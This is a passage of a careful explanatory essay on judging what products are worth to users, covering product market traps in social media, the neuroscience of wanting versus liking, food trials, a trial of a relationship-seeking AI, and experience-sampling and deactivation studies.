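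individual surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

The surplus from the product's existence compares using it with a world where nobody does:

existence surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0)

Economists normally assume that a product's users don't affect non-users. In that case *u*(0, *X*) equals *u*(0, 0), and individual surplus equals existence surplus. Bursztyn and colleagues drop this assumption and set only *u*(0, 0) to zero. A person is in a "product market trap" if their individual surplus is positive but their existence surplus is negative, meaning they choose to use a product they would rather nobody had.

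More than 1,000 students took part, with money at stake. In the first step, each active user chose between keeping their account and being paid various sums to leave it for four weeks, until the researchers knew their price, the lowest sum they would accept, to within $20. A computer would then draw an offer, and a selected student whose price was below the offer would receive the full offer for quitting. Overstating the price could not raise the payment, but could make a student miss an offer they would rather have accepted. The researchers would check profiles and phone screenshots to confirm that people had left.

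In the second step, the students again named their price for leaving, this time if the researchers also paid every other participant at their university to leave. The researchers said they would go ahead if they recruited two-thirds of the university's students. In the third step, one student, picked at random, would decide whether all the participants left together. The others would receive just enough money to make up for leaving, so the student needn't worry about harming them. A student who wanted the shutdown could show how much by turning down money offered for keeping things as they were.

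The table shows the averages for active users over four weeks. A negative number in the third column is the amount they would pay to have everyone leave, including themselves.

| | Value of access if others stay | Value of access if others are also paid to leave | Value of the product's existence | Implied value of being without it while others stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $55 | $39 | −$24 | −$79 |
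| Instagram | $47 | $37 | −$6 | −$53 |
| Map apps | $49 | $41 | $17 | −$32 |

The last column is existence surplus minus individual surplus, which cancels *u*(1, *X*) and leaves *u*(0, *X*), because *u*(0, 0) is zero. For TikTok this is −24 − 55 = −79, so being the only one without TikTok for four weeks is about $79 worse than a world without it. For Instagram it is −6 − 47 = −53. The TikTok and Instagram averages in the first three columns come from the November 2024 manuscript, and Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) repeat them in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief adapted from the published article. Sunstein and Donaldson give $59 and $28 for TikTok, from an earlier working paper that the Becker Friedman Institute summarises.

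The evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay to have everyone leave, against 46 percent of Instagram users. Based on the spread of the answers, the standard error (the typical size of chance error in an average) is about $7 for Instagram, so the true average could easily be zero rather than −$6. TikTok's average of −$24 is nearly five standard errors below zero.

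The map apps served as a control, because few people fear exclusion for lacking one. Their existence surplus stayed positive, and only 5 percent of respondents would prefer a world without them, so the third step probably doesn't push every product's value below zero. But the value of maps still fell by $32 between the first step and the third. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest this may be because students dislike big technology companies, digital products in general or other people's phone use. Instagram's value fell by $53, which is $21 more than the fall for maps. If the other $32 has the same causes in both cases, exclusion explains less than half of Instagram's fall. Adding $32 back would make both platforms' existence surplus positive, at $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram. That correction is too large if students have good reasons to want fewer phones around them, but the averages alone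 can't establish that fear of missing out makes the surpluses negative.

The students' explanations support a social motive, though less clearly for TikTok. Among Instagram users who would rather live in a world without it, 76 percent mentioned fear of missing out when asked why they stayed. Among the equivalent TikTok users, 40 percent mentioned fear of missing out, 33 percent addiction and 31 percent entertainment. When the researchers asked these TikTok users how they would feel if they were the only one to leave, a third said they wouldn't much mind.

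The samples are also selective. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused probably value the platforms more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 percent would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who joined. The mass deactivation never took place because the researchers didn't recruit enough students at any university. Participants in the Instagram survey had put its chances at about 45 percent on average, and any one student was very unlikely to be the one whose answer decided it, so they had less reason to answer carefully in the third step than in the first. It is somewhat reassuring that those who thought the shutdown more likely did not value Instagram's existence more highly. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the result because they have since founded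 Nomo, a company that organises group breaks from social media.

Even if the figures are right, they don't imply that a typical student should quit TikTok, because a user who leaves alone goes from −$24 to −$79, a loss of $55. Someone advising that student should go by individual surplus, while a university or regulator that can act on everyone should go by existence surplus. A company that looks only at uptake has an incentive to make life worse for people who stay away, because doing so can raise use. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of TikTok hiding video comments from people without an account.

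### The case for uptake after correction

Corrected uptake is good evidence of what people value when the options cost the same and are equally easy to reach. If two clips are one swipe apart and a hypothetical user always watches the cooking and skips the football, price, effort and a lack of alternatives can't explain the choice. Uptake also shows how much people will give up to keep something. If a student turns down an offer of $40 to leave TikTok for four weeks, any account of what TikTok is worth to that student has to explain the refusal.

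Defenders of inferring values from behaviour trust it partly because acting usually takes more effort than talking. Anyone can claim to love opera, but faking that love by attending one can take four hours. By the same argument, choices that take little effort deserve less trust. A click takes a second, so it is weak evidence of what someone values. A system that gives it the same weight as an hour's journey to see a friend ignores the effort that makes behaviour informative.

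People also base their choices on things only they know. The constructed user knows how tired they are tonight, which friend will want to talk about a clip tomorrow, and that the book by the bed is dull. All of these affect whether the user opens the app, but a questionnaire would have to ask about each one, since the user might not think to mention them. A bad day at work or a well-timed notification can also affect that choice, whether or not the user enjoys what comes next.

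## Separating wanting from liking

A notification can bring someone to an app without making the app any more enjoyable. In neuroscience, *wanting* is the motivational pull towards a reward, often triggered by a cue such as a notification. *Liking* is the pleasure of having the reward. The two normally rise and fall together. When they don't, uptake can overstate what people get out of a product, even after correcting for price, effort and the influence of friends.

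"Wanting" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Someone who wants to learn Spanish, in the everyday sense, has a goal and some idea of what reaching it would be like. In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) hold that such desires depend largely on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, while wanting in the narrower sense depends more on deeper systems that respond to cues and don't need elaborate expectations. The constructed user's ideal of 40 minutes is an everyday desire. The urge to open the app at midnight may be wanting in the narrower sense, and the user can have both at once.

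### How wanting could grow on its own

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed the *incentive-sensitization theory* in 1993 to explain drug addiction. The usual account was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) point out that this doesn't explain why people become addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, or cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. It also doesn't explain why people often relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended.

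Robinson and Berridge's theory starts with dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Cells in the midbrain release it into regions further forward, including the nucleus accumbens, and this pathway forms the core of the *mesolimbic* system. When an animal meets a cue for a reward, the system makes the cue attractive and hard to ignore, and triggers an urge to get the reward. They call this property *incentive salience*. On their account, dopamine produces the urge but not the pleasure that follows.

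Pleasure depends on smaller and more fragile systems. One of the "hedonic hotspots" that Berridge and colleagues describe in rats takes up about a cubic millimetre, less than a tenth of the nucleus accumbens. An opioid drug injected there doubles or triples a rat's signs of pleasure at a sweet taste. At nearly every other site in the nucleus accumbens, the same injection increases the rat's desire for food as much as it does in the hotspot, but doesn't increase its pleasure. The hotspots also have to work together. Blocking opioid receptors in a second hotspot cancels the extra pleasure from stimulating the first but leaves the extra wanting intact.

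Repeated drug use with breaks in between can make the mesolimbic system react more strongly. This change, called *sensitization*, can last for years after the drug use stops. Because the sensitized system produces wanting rather than pleasure, wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study in which drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Steady enjoyment ratings therefore don't rule out a growing gap between wanting and liking.

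The extra wanting comes in bursts, mostly when the person encounters a cue in a place where they are used to getting the drug. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette until near the end of a long flight, when they will soon be able to have one. Stress and excitement can strengthen the bursts. How easily people become sensitized depends on their genes, sex and past stress, among other things. Only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, so exposure to a strong reward, or even heavy use of it, is weak evidence of sensitization.

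### Faces, runways and a cue for salt

Rats' facial expressions give some indication of their pleasure. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In the 1980s Berridge, like most researchers, thought dopamine caused pleasure, and so expected rats without dopamine to lick less. The experimenters destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant regions. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward by themselves, but they licked normally when someone put sugar solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine was not responsible for pleasure or for learning about it.

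Raising dopamine increases wanting but, again, has little effect on liking. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that left them with 70 percent more dopamine outside their brain cells. While learning to run down an alley for sweet breakfast cereal, the mutants left the start box sooner than ordinary mice and paused about a tenth as often, although they ran no faster once they were moving. They showed no more signs of pleasure than ordinary mice when they drank sugar solution.

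The same behaviour has another explanation. *Putting desire on a budget* describes experiments in which changing an animal's dopamine did not alter which food it preferred when it could eat without working, but more dopamine made it work harder for the food it preferred. Dopamine may therefore make effort less of a deterrent instead of making rewards more attractive. In the inequality used earlier for the app and the book, it would lower *c*, the cost of an option, without changing *v*, its value. Under either explanation, an animal can pursue something more eagerly without enjoying it more.

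In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether wanting is a memory of past pleasure, so that a cue attracts an animal because good things followed it before. They used a cue that had only ever been followed by something disgusting. A metal lever slid into a rat's cage, and then a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After at least 50 such pairings, the rats turned away whenever the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

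One night, the experimenters gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the lever appeared again, without any salt solution. The rats went to it the first time it appeared that day, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards a second lever that predicted sugar, and a third that predicted nothing, did not change. A rat relying on memory alone should have avoided the salt lever until it had tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. The result fits the psychologist Frederick Toates's proposal, described in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, that the pull of a learned cue depends on the animal's state when it meets the cue.

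The experiment separates wanting from past pleasure, but not from present pleasure. More than 80 percent of the rats also made the facial movements of pleasure towards the end of the lever's appearances, and they liked the salt when it came later that day. The experiment also supports treating wanting as evidence of value. The rats' attraction to the lever reflected their bodies' need for salt, even though all their past experience of it had been unpleasant. Someone judging by their earlier reactions would have withheld the salt.

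Wanting and liking separate more completely in experiments that Robinson and Berridge call "wanting what hurts". Researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region that can activate the mesolimbic system, whenever rats came across a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept coming back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though the shocks remained unpleasant.

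Some experiments separate wanting from liking by stimulating the amygdala through an implanted optical fibre, which no product does. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or a condition such as addiction. On this view, the ordinary assumption is that people want what they like, so anyone who claims that a product creates more wanting than liking has to give evidence for it.

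### The theory after thirty years

Some of the best evidence in people comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells. Patients with too little dopamine rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting them. Without medication, they are less likely than others to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. But Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 percent of patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may feel strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or internet use. Some patients crave the medication itself and visit several neurologists to get more, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

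Other theories explain addiction mainly by withdrawal, habit or weak self-control. Robinson and Berridge accept that all three contribute, but they doubt that habit can be the whole explanation, because addicted people often have to find new ways to get money and locate a dealer. They think addicted people still choose to take the drug, but that excessive wanting "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". If so, records of their choices will look ordinary. A person may resist twenty times, adjust to prices and threats, and still choose the drug because wanting has given it extra weight.

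Researchers still dispute how widely the theory applies, even among drugs. Critics point to brain scans in which heroin gave dependent users a high but released no measurable dopamine. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply that these users were on methadone and had taken their last dose only a day before, so tolerance could have hidden any sensitization. They cite other scans in which opioids did release dopamine in people who were not dependent on them, but concede that the human evidence is limited and somewhat contradictory.

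The evidence is weaker still for food, gambling and apps. The theory was originally about drugs, though Robinson and Berridge now believe that some vulnerable people may become sensitized through an activity alone. Their main evidence is that gambling cues trigger unusually strong mesolimbic reactions in compulsive gamblers, as food cues do in some binge eaters. But these studies compare people who already have a problem with people who don't, so they can't show whether the brain difference came before the behaviour or after it. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* makes the same point about similar comparisons.

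Research on uncertain rewards suggests how a product might have this effect. Rats find a cue more attractive if food follows it half the time than if food always follows. A video feed also offers uncertain rewards, since the next clip may be dull or enjoyable. This similarity is a reason to test whether users open a feed more readily when its quality is less predictable, though it doesn't show that feeds sensitize their users.

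### Measuring the two in people

Asking people how much they want something and how much they like it may not separate wanting from liking. Someone asked how much they want a piece of chocolate will probably imagine eating it and report how good that would be. The two answers can then agree because both are forecasts of pleasure. Havermans (2011) made this criticism of food research in *You Say It's Liking, I Say It's Wanting…*, and Finlayson and Dalton (2012) replied in *Current progress in the assessment of 'liking' vs. 'wanting' food in human appetite*.

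Researchers can measure wanting through behaviour instead of asking people to describe it. In a forced-choice task, a person picks between two foods, and the researcher treats a faster choice as a sign of stronger "implicit wanting". *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that in lean people a meal did not reduce implicit wanting in the same way as it reduced hunger. People with high binge-eating scores showed more implicit wanting for sweet, fatty foods. But speed is an ambiguous measure, because people also choose quickly when a food is familiar or when they are sure it tastes better.

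*Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans* (Pool et al., 2016), a review of the field, found that researchers also use "wanting" and "liking" inconsistently. The inconsistency matters most for liking. People who rate a food while eating it are reporting pleasure, but people who rate a photograph of it are predicting pleasure. If people work hard for a food they expected to enjoy and then find it bland, ratings made while eating indicate more wanting than liking, but ratings of the photograph indicate no gap.

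People also don't always notice what they want. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons gave them nothing, and often insisted that they had tried each equally, but they had kept choosing the cocaine. If the cocaine didn't appeal to them, they were like Quinn's Radio Man, and Heathwood would give their presses no weight, even though their uptake looks like a clear preference.

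A cleaner measure would copy a test used on rats. A cue for sugar appears for 30 seconds, and the rat works harder for sugar during that time, even though none arrives. Berridge and colleagues report that injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens increases this extra effort only while the cue is present, and doesn't increase the rat's signs of pleasure at the taste of sugar. The human version would vary the cue at random, record what people do, and ask them to rate the reward only once they have it.

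Suppose the app sends the constructed user a notification with no news in it on randomly chosen evenings. The user opens the app within five minutes on 60 percent of those evenings, compared with 20 percent of other evenings at the same hour, and rates the visits at 62 out of 100 in both cases. The notification has tripled the chance of a visit without making visits any better. The extra visits may still be worthwhile, because 62 is slightly above the 60 for other leisure, and a reminder of something pleasant can be useful. A better sign of excess wanting would be the notification growing more effective over several months while the ratings of the visits it causes fall below 60.

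### Eating more at the same pleasantness

In one food trial, people appeared to eat more without enjoying the food more. Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, kept 20 adults in a research hospital for four weeks. Each person had two weeks of ultra-processed meals, which consist largely of industrially made foods, and two weeks of minimally processed ones, in random order. The meals offered had similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they wanted. They ate about 500 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet but rated the two diets as similarly pleasant. Staff prepared every meal, so the savings in cooking time that Cutler and colleagues studied can't explain the difference.

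Eating speed and calorie density may help explain why people took in more calories on the ultra-processed diet, so the result doesn't show that the food increased wanting and left liking unchanged. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and soft food can be eaten before the body has had time to register fullness. The solid food in those meals also had more calories per gram. In an invented example, a person who eats a kilogram of solid food a day takes in 500 kcal more if it has 1.9 kcal per gram instead of 1.4. That person could want both diets equally and eat the same weight of food on each.

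Newer trials fit these explanations at least as well. *Ultra-processed foods cause weight gain and increased energy intake associated with reduced chewing frequency* (Hamano et al., 2024) reports that nine overweight Japanese men ate about 800 kcal a day more, and chewed less, during a week of ultra-processed food. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health*, Dicken and colleagues (2025) gave 55 adults in England eight weeks each of ultra-processed and minimally processed diets that followed official nutritional advice. People lost weight on both, but about twice as much on the minimally processed diet. Both the processing and the contents of the food seem to matter.

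The food trials mainly show that consumption can rise sharply without a matching rise in rated pleasure. The extra 500 kcal are therefore poor evidence that people valued the ultra-processed diet more, whether the cause was wanting, texture or calories per gram. The cause does affect the remedy, because eating more slowly would help if the cause was texture but would do little if a cue was making people reach for food.

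### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same split in conversations with AI, in a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" the model was, meaning how much warmth, humour, simulated emotion and interest in a personal bond it showed. To do so, they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this style, and added or subtracted it at different strengths to produce five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with the unaltered model at 0.

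The study randomly assigned which version each person talked to, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. A second group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered further questions about a month later.

After each conversation, people rated how engaging they found the model on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or only about 3 points in total, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting to like the cold versions. People rated warm and cold versions as equally helpful throughout.

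Attachment moved the other way. Kirk and colleagues' main measure of wanting was *separation distress*, which people reported each week by rating their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose by about 2 points a week overall. People who had talked to a warm version were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Over the same weeks, their sense that the AI understood them declined.

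The researchers then sorted people by whether each person's liking and separation distress had gone up or down:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Separation distress fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23.0 percent of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less. They call the reverse pattern, which 13.8 percent showed, healthy satiation.

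On its own, the 23.0 percent of people whose distress rose while their liking fell is less striking than it looks. Distress rose for 68.2 percent of people and liking fell for 41.1 percent. If the two changes were unrelated, about 0.682 × 0.411 = 28 percent of people would show both. The actual share is lower, so liking and distress tended to move together, which is consistent with the ordinary assumption about wanting. The sorting also used only the direction of each trend, not its size, so a person whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as one who came to find the AI tedious.

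The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. The share of people who fell into the dependency group was about 4 percentage points higher with a warm version of the model than with a cold one, or one more person in every 23. The difference was about 9 points, or one more in every 11, between people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one. So the model's style and the subject had a modest effect.

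It is less clear whether that effect was on wanting. Sadness at parting is a loose proxy for wanting, since people are often sad at the end of a holiday because they enjoyed it, and may feel no urge to book another. Distress also rose in every arm of the trial, including among people talking to the cold versions. It rose faster with warmer versions, but the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

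The timing raises a further doubt, because most of the rise came in the fourth and last week. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant losing daily access to the AI. People may have become sadder because the question now referred to a bigger loss, even if they had felt no growing pull toward the AI before then.

Kirk and colleagues also gave people a chance to act on their attachment. At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI or leave at once, and 44 percent said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice those after a single session, but people had not been randomly assigned to one session or a month. Warm versions as a whole did not draw significantly more goodbyes than cold ones. Many people may have stayed out of politeness or curiosity, and saying goodbye is different from choosing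 to return.

After four weeks, psychosocial health was not measurably better among people who used a warm version than among those who used a cold one. On a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference was zero (±0.05 standard deviations), so the trial could have detected quite a small benefit. Loneliness and social connection didn't differ clearly either. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this gain shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But compared with the single-session group, people who discussed politics had improved and people who discussed personal matters had not changed, which suggests that personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

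The trial also found that people, unlike Tinbergen's gull chicks, preferred a moderate version (strength +0.5) to the most extreme one. Attachment peaked at the same strength. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.28 on this scale, and models had been getting warmer each year.

The finding that warmth loses much of its advantage doesn't depend on how wanting is measured. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would have overestimated the later gap in engagingness almost threefold, which matters for systems that learn from quick ratings. Testing the claim about wanting requires a different kind of trial, because the researchers paid people to turn up every weekday and so could not observe how often they would have come back unprompted. A new trial could let people use the AI as much or as little as they liked for several months, and ask how they felt both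 during the conversations and at other times of day.

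## Sampling enjoyment while it happens

Researchers often measure momentary enjoyment through *experience sampling*, asking people at many moments in daily life what they are doing and how they feel. In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a BlackBerry to carry for a week. The device signalled at a random moment in each of seven two-hour blocks a day. Random timing prevents people from choosing when to report, since they would tend to pick the moments that stood out.

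At every signal, a study of the constructed user would ask what the user is doing, who they are with, and how pleasant the moment feels from 0 to 100. The study would need to compare ratings made while using the app with the same person's ratings at the same time of day while doing something else. Among 909 women on a working day, Krueger and Kahneman found that good feelings peaked at noon and in the evening, while tiredness fell and then rose again. An app that people mostly open in bed would therefore look tiring even if it had no effect on them.

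Confirming a gap as small as 62 against 60 takes many ratings. If the user spends 90 minutes of the 14 hours on an app, about five signals a week will arrive during use. Suppose the user's ratings vary from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 15 points. With *n* ratings on the app and *n* off it, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/*n*). Reducing it to 1 point, half the size of the gap, takes 450 ratings of each kind, and collecting those on the app would take 600 days. The phone could prompt more often during use, or a researcher could average the gaps of many users, though the researcher would then learn little about any one of them.

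### Reconstructing the previous day

The *day reconstruction method* needs only one sitting of 45 to 75 minutes. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)*, ask people to write a diary of the previous day as a series of episodes, with the time each began and ended. People don't hand in the diary, so they can note things they wouldn't tell a researcher. They then open a second envelope of questions, which they don't see earlier because it might change which episodes they pick. For each episode, they say what they were doing, where and with whom, and rate twelve feelings from 0 to 6, including "happy", "tired" and "impatient for it to end".

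Researchers can weight the feelings in each episode by its length, as the rule for total utility requires, but people are again relying on memory, though only of the day before. The same team's *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) reports that the answers of 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling.

The method may work less well for phone use, because the episodes people write down usually last between 15 minutes and two hours. If the constructed user's 90 minutes consist of nine visits, the average visit lasts ten minutes, and the user will record many of them only as part of episodes called "lunch" or "on the train". A phone log can fill in the missing visits, but not how the user felt during them.

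### The displaced activity and the hour after

The 60 for other leisure is an average over many activities. A better comparison is between the app and the specific activity it displaces, including how the user feels after each. The table uses invented ratings for one hour of each activity and for the hour that follows. Totals are in point-minutes, and the app's total is (62 + 54) × 60 = 6,960.

| What the app displaces | During | Hour after | Total | App's advantage |
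|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another video app | 59 | 54 | 6,780 | +180 |
| Reading | 60 | 58 | 7,080 | −120 |
| A call with a friend | 70 | 60 | 7,800 | −840 |

The app scores 120 point-minutes higher than reading if we count only the hour of use, but 120 lower if we also count the next hour, because the user feels 4 points worse after the app than after a book. It scores higher than another video app either way. A researcher can ask the user at each prompt what they would otherwise be doing, but people may guess wrongly or name something respectable. It is more reliable to make the app unavailable on randomly chosen evenings and see what the user does.

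### Relaxed during television, passive afterwards

Television was the first mass entertainment that researchers studied closely in this way. The psychologists Robert Kubey and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi collected reports from 1,200 people in nine studies over 13 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV* (1990). About 90 percent of the time, people were watching because they wanted to. They felt relaxed while the set was on, but less relaxed after turning it off than before they started. People felt more relaxed, were in a better mood and could concentrate better after reading than after watching television.

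Viewers also got less satisfaction the longer they watched. In Education Week's *Tune In, Zone Out* (1990), Kubey describes a passivity that continues after viewing and makes it harder to get up and do something active. If so, some later viewing happens because stopping takes effort, and total viewing time overstates how much people value the last programme of the evening.

Kuykendall, Lei and colleagues (2020) raise an objection in *Leisure Choices and Employee Well-Being* that applies to the comparison with reading. Earlier studies compared the average rating of everyone who was watching television with that of everyone doing something else, but the two groups may contain different people. Wealthier people, for instance, tend to be slightly happier and to do more sport, so sport may look more enjoyable than it is.

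This error can reverse a result. Suppose one person rates an app at 72 and other leisure at 70, and another rates them at 42 and 40. The first contributes 10 ratings of the app and 30 of other leisure, while the second contributes 30 and 10. The pooled average for the app is (10 × 72 + 30 × 42) / 40 = 49.5, and for other leisure it is 62.5. The app appears 13 points worse, though both people rate it 2 points higher.

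Kuykendall and colleagues used day reconstruction to compare each person's television watching with the same person's other leisure. People found television as relaxing as their other activities, and it took their minds off work just as well. But it gave them less sense of meaning, skill and connection with others, and they were less satisfied with the time. If the researchers had asked only about relaxation, they would have found no difference. The method can't show that television caused the difference, since the same person may choose television on worse days.

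### Desires that conflict with goals

Hofmann and colleagues asked about wanting rather than pleasure. At each signal, people reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. Of the 7,827 desires reported, about 47 percent conflicted with another goal to some degree, but only 9 percent conflicted strongly. The strength of a desire was almost uncorrelated with how much it conflicted, so the strength of an urge to open an app doesn't show whether the person sees a reason not to.

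In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012), people who tried to resist a desire acted on it anyway 17 percent of the time. For media, which included television, the internet, phones and games, the figure was 42 percent, the highest for any type of desire. That figure includes partial lapses, such as checking the phone once after meaning to avoid it all evening. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were students, who usually have studying they ought to be doing.

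People who report little conflict are not always happy with their use. In these data, people with high self-control had fewer conflicts and resisted less often. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) likewise describes such people as not necessarily better at resisting desires in the moment. They may have kept temptation out of reach, for instance by deleting an app. They would then report little conflict about the app when prompted, even though they had decided against using it.

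Recording when a user feels conflicted can show which minutes are in dispute. Suppose the constructed user reports no conflict during 40 of the 90 minutes and rates them at 67, but feels conflicted during the other 50 and rates them at 58. The average is still (40 × 67 + 50 × 58) / 90 = 62. But the conflicted minutes are less pleasant than other leisure, so both the user's feelings and their goals count against those minutes.

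### Errors in the ratings

Low ratings may reflect the mood that led people to use a product rather than the product's effect on them. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi found that people were in a lower mood before a heavy night of television than before a light one, which makes heavy viewing look worse than it is. Comparing mood before and during use can make a product look better than it is, because bad moods often lift by themselves. If a user's mood rises from 50 to 62 while using an app, but would have risen to 58 without it, the app added 4 points rather than 12.

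People may also ignore a prompt because they are absorbed. Hofmann's participants answered 92 percent of their prompts, but a study with more missing answers could get the direction of a 2-point gap wrong. Suppose the user answers 80 percent of the prompts on the app, with an average of 62. The true average is 65.6 if the unanswered moments would have averaged 80, and 58.6 if they would have averaged 45. The phone's log shows what was on the screen at the missed prompts, so a researcher can at least check whether those prompts came during particular kinds of clip.

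Answering also changes the experience. Hofmann's questionnaire took 2.3 minutes on average, longer than many short videos, and being asked "How do you feel?" may interrupt the absorption the researcher wants to measure. Researchers can check for such effects by randomly varying the number of prompts and seeing whether people who get more of them use or rate the app differently.

Guilt is a harder case because it makes the moment itself less pleasant. A further analysis of the German data found that people gained much less happiness from giving in to a temptation than from acting on a desire they had no reason to resist. Guilt, pride and regret statistically accounted for most of the difference. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi found that more educated viewers were more likely to wish they were doing something other than watching television, and connected this with snobbery about mass culture. If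 the constructed user rates the app at 62 but would rate it at 68 without the guilt, the 62 is an accurate report of how the evening feels. But the low rating and the stated ideal may not be independent evidence against the app, because the ideal may have caused the guilt. Asking about guilt separately makes this easier to spot.

Finally, people use the rating scale differently. Comparing each person with themselves corrects for a tendency to rate everything high or low, but not for differences in range. A 2-point gap means more from someone whose ratings stay between 55 and 65 than from someone who uses the whole scale. Dividing each gap by that person's own standard deviation helps, but it also hides real differences in how much people's feelings vary.

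### Paying people to stay away

An experiment can account for low mood causing use. If researchers choose at random who stops using a product, people in low moods should be equally common in both groups, so a later difference in mood is probably an effect of stopping.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind, run before the 2020 American election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered a random 27 percent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for just the first week, so that everyone would feel they were in a study about quitting. At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

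Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the many outcomes tested. The usual non-experimental methods, applied to the same data, gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that an earlier Facebook trial, published in 2020, found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations after four weeks, compared with effects of about 0.05 in the later trial. During the earlier trial, researchers also texted people daily to ask about their mood. The answers moved in the same direction as the final survey, but the change was not statistically significant. The evidence for a gain is therefore stronger for how people looked back on the month than for how they felt during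 it. The later trial relied entirely on people's memory of the past four weeks.

Both trials also compare the platforms with whatever replaced them. Self-reports in the 2020 trial suggested that people spent much of the freed time offline. In the later trial, phone tracking of some participants showed that most of the freed time went to other apps. People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day and spent about as long on their phones as before. The later trial therefore mostly compares the platforms with other apps, as in the first row of the invented table, and provides little evidence about replacing Instagram with an offline activity such as a walk.

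Players misjudge how long they play, so video game researchers similarly use play time logged by publishers. These studies have found at most a weak link between hours played and wellbeing. But logs correct only the measurement of play time, and players still choose how long to play, so low mood can cause long hours.

### What effects this small can show

An improvement in mood of 0.060 standard deviations after a few weeks without Facebook would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. That is about a fifth of the average benefit of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

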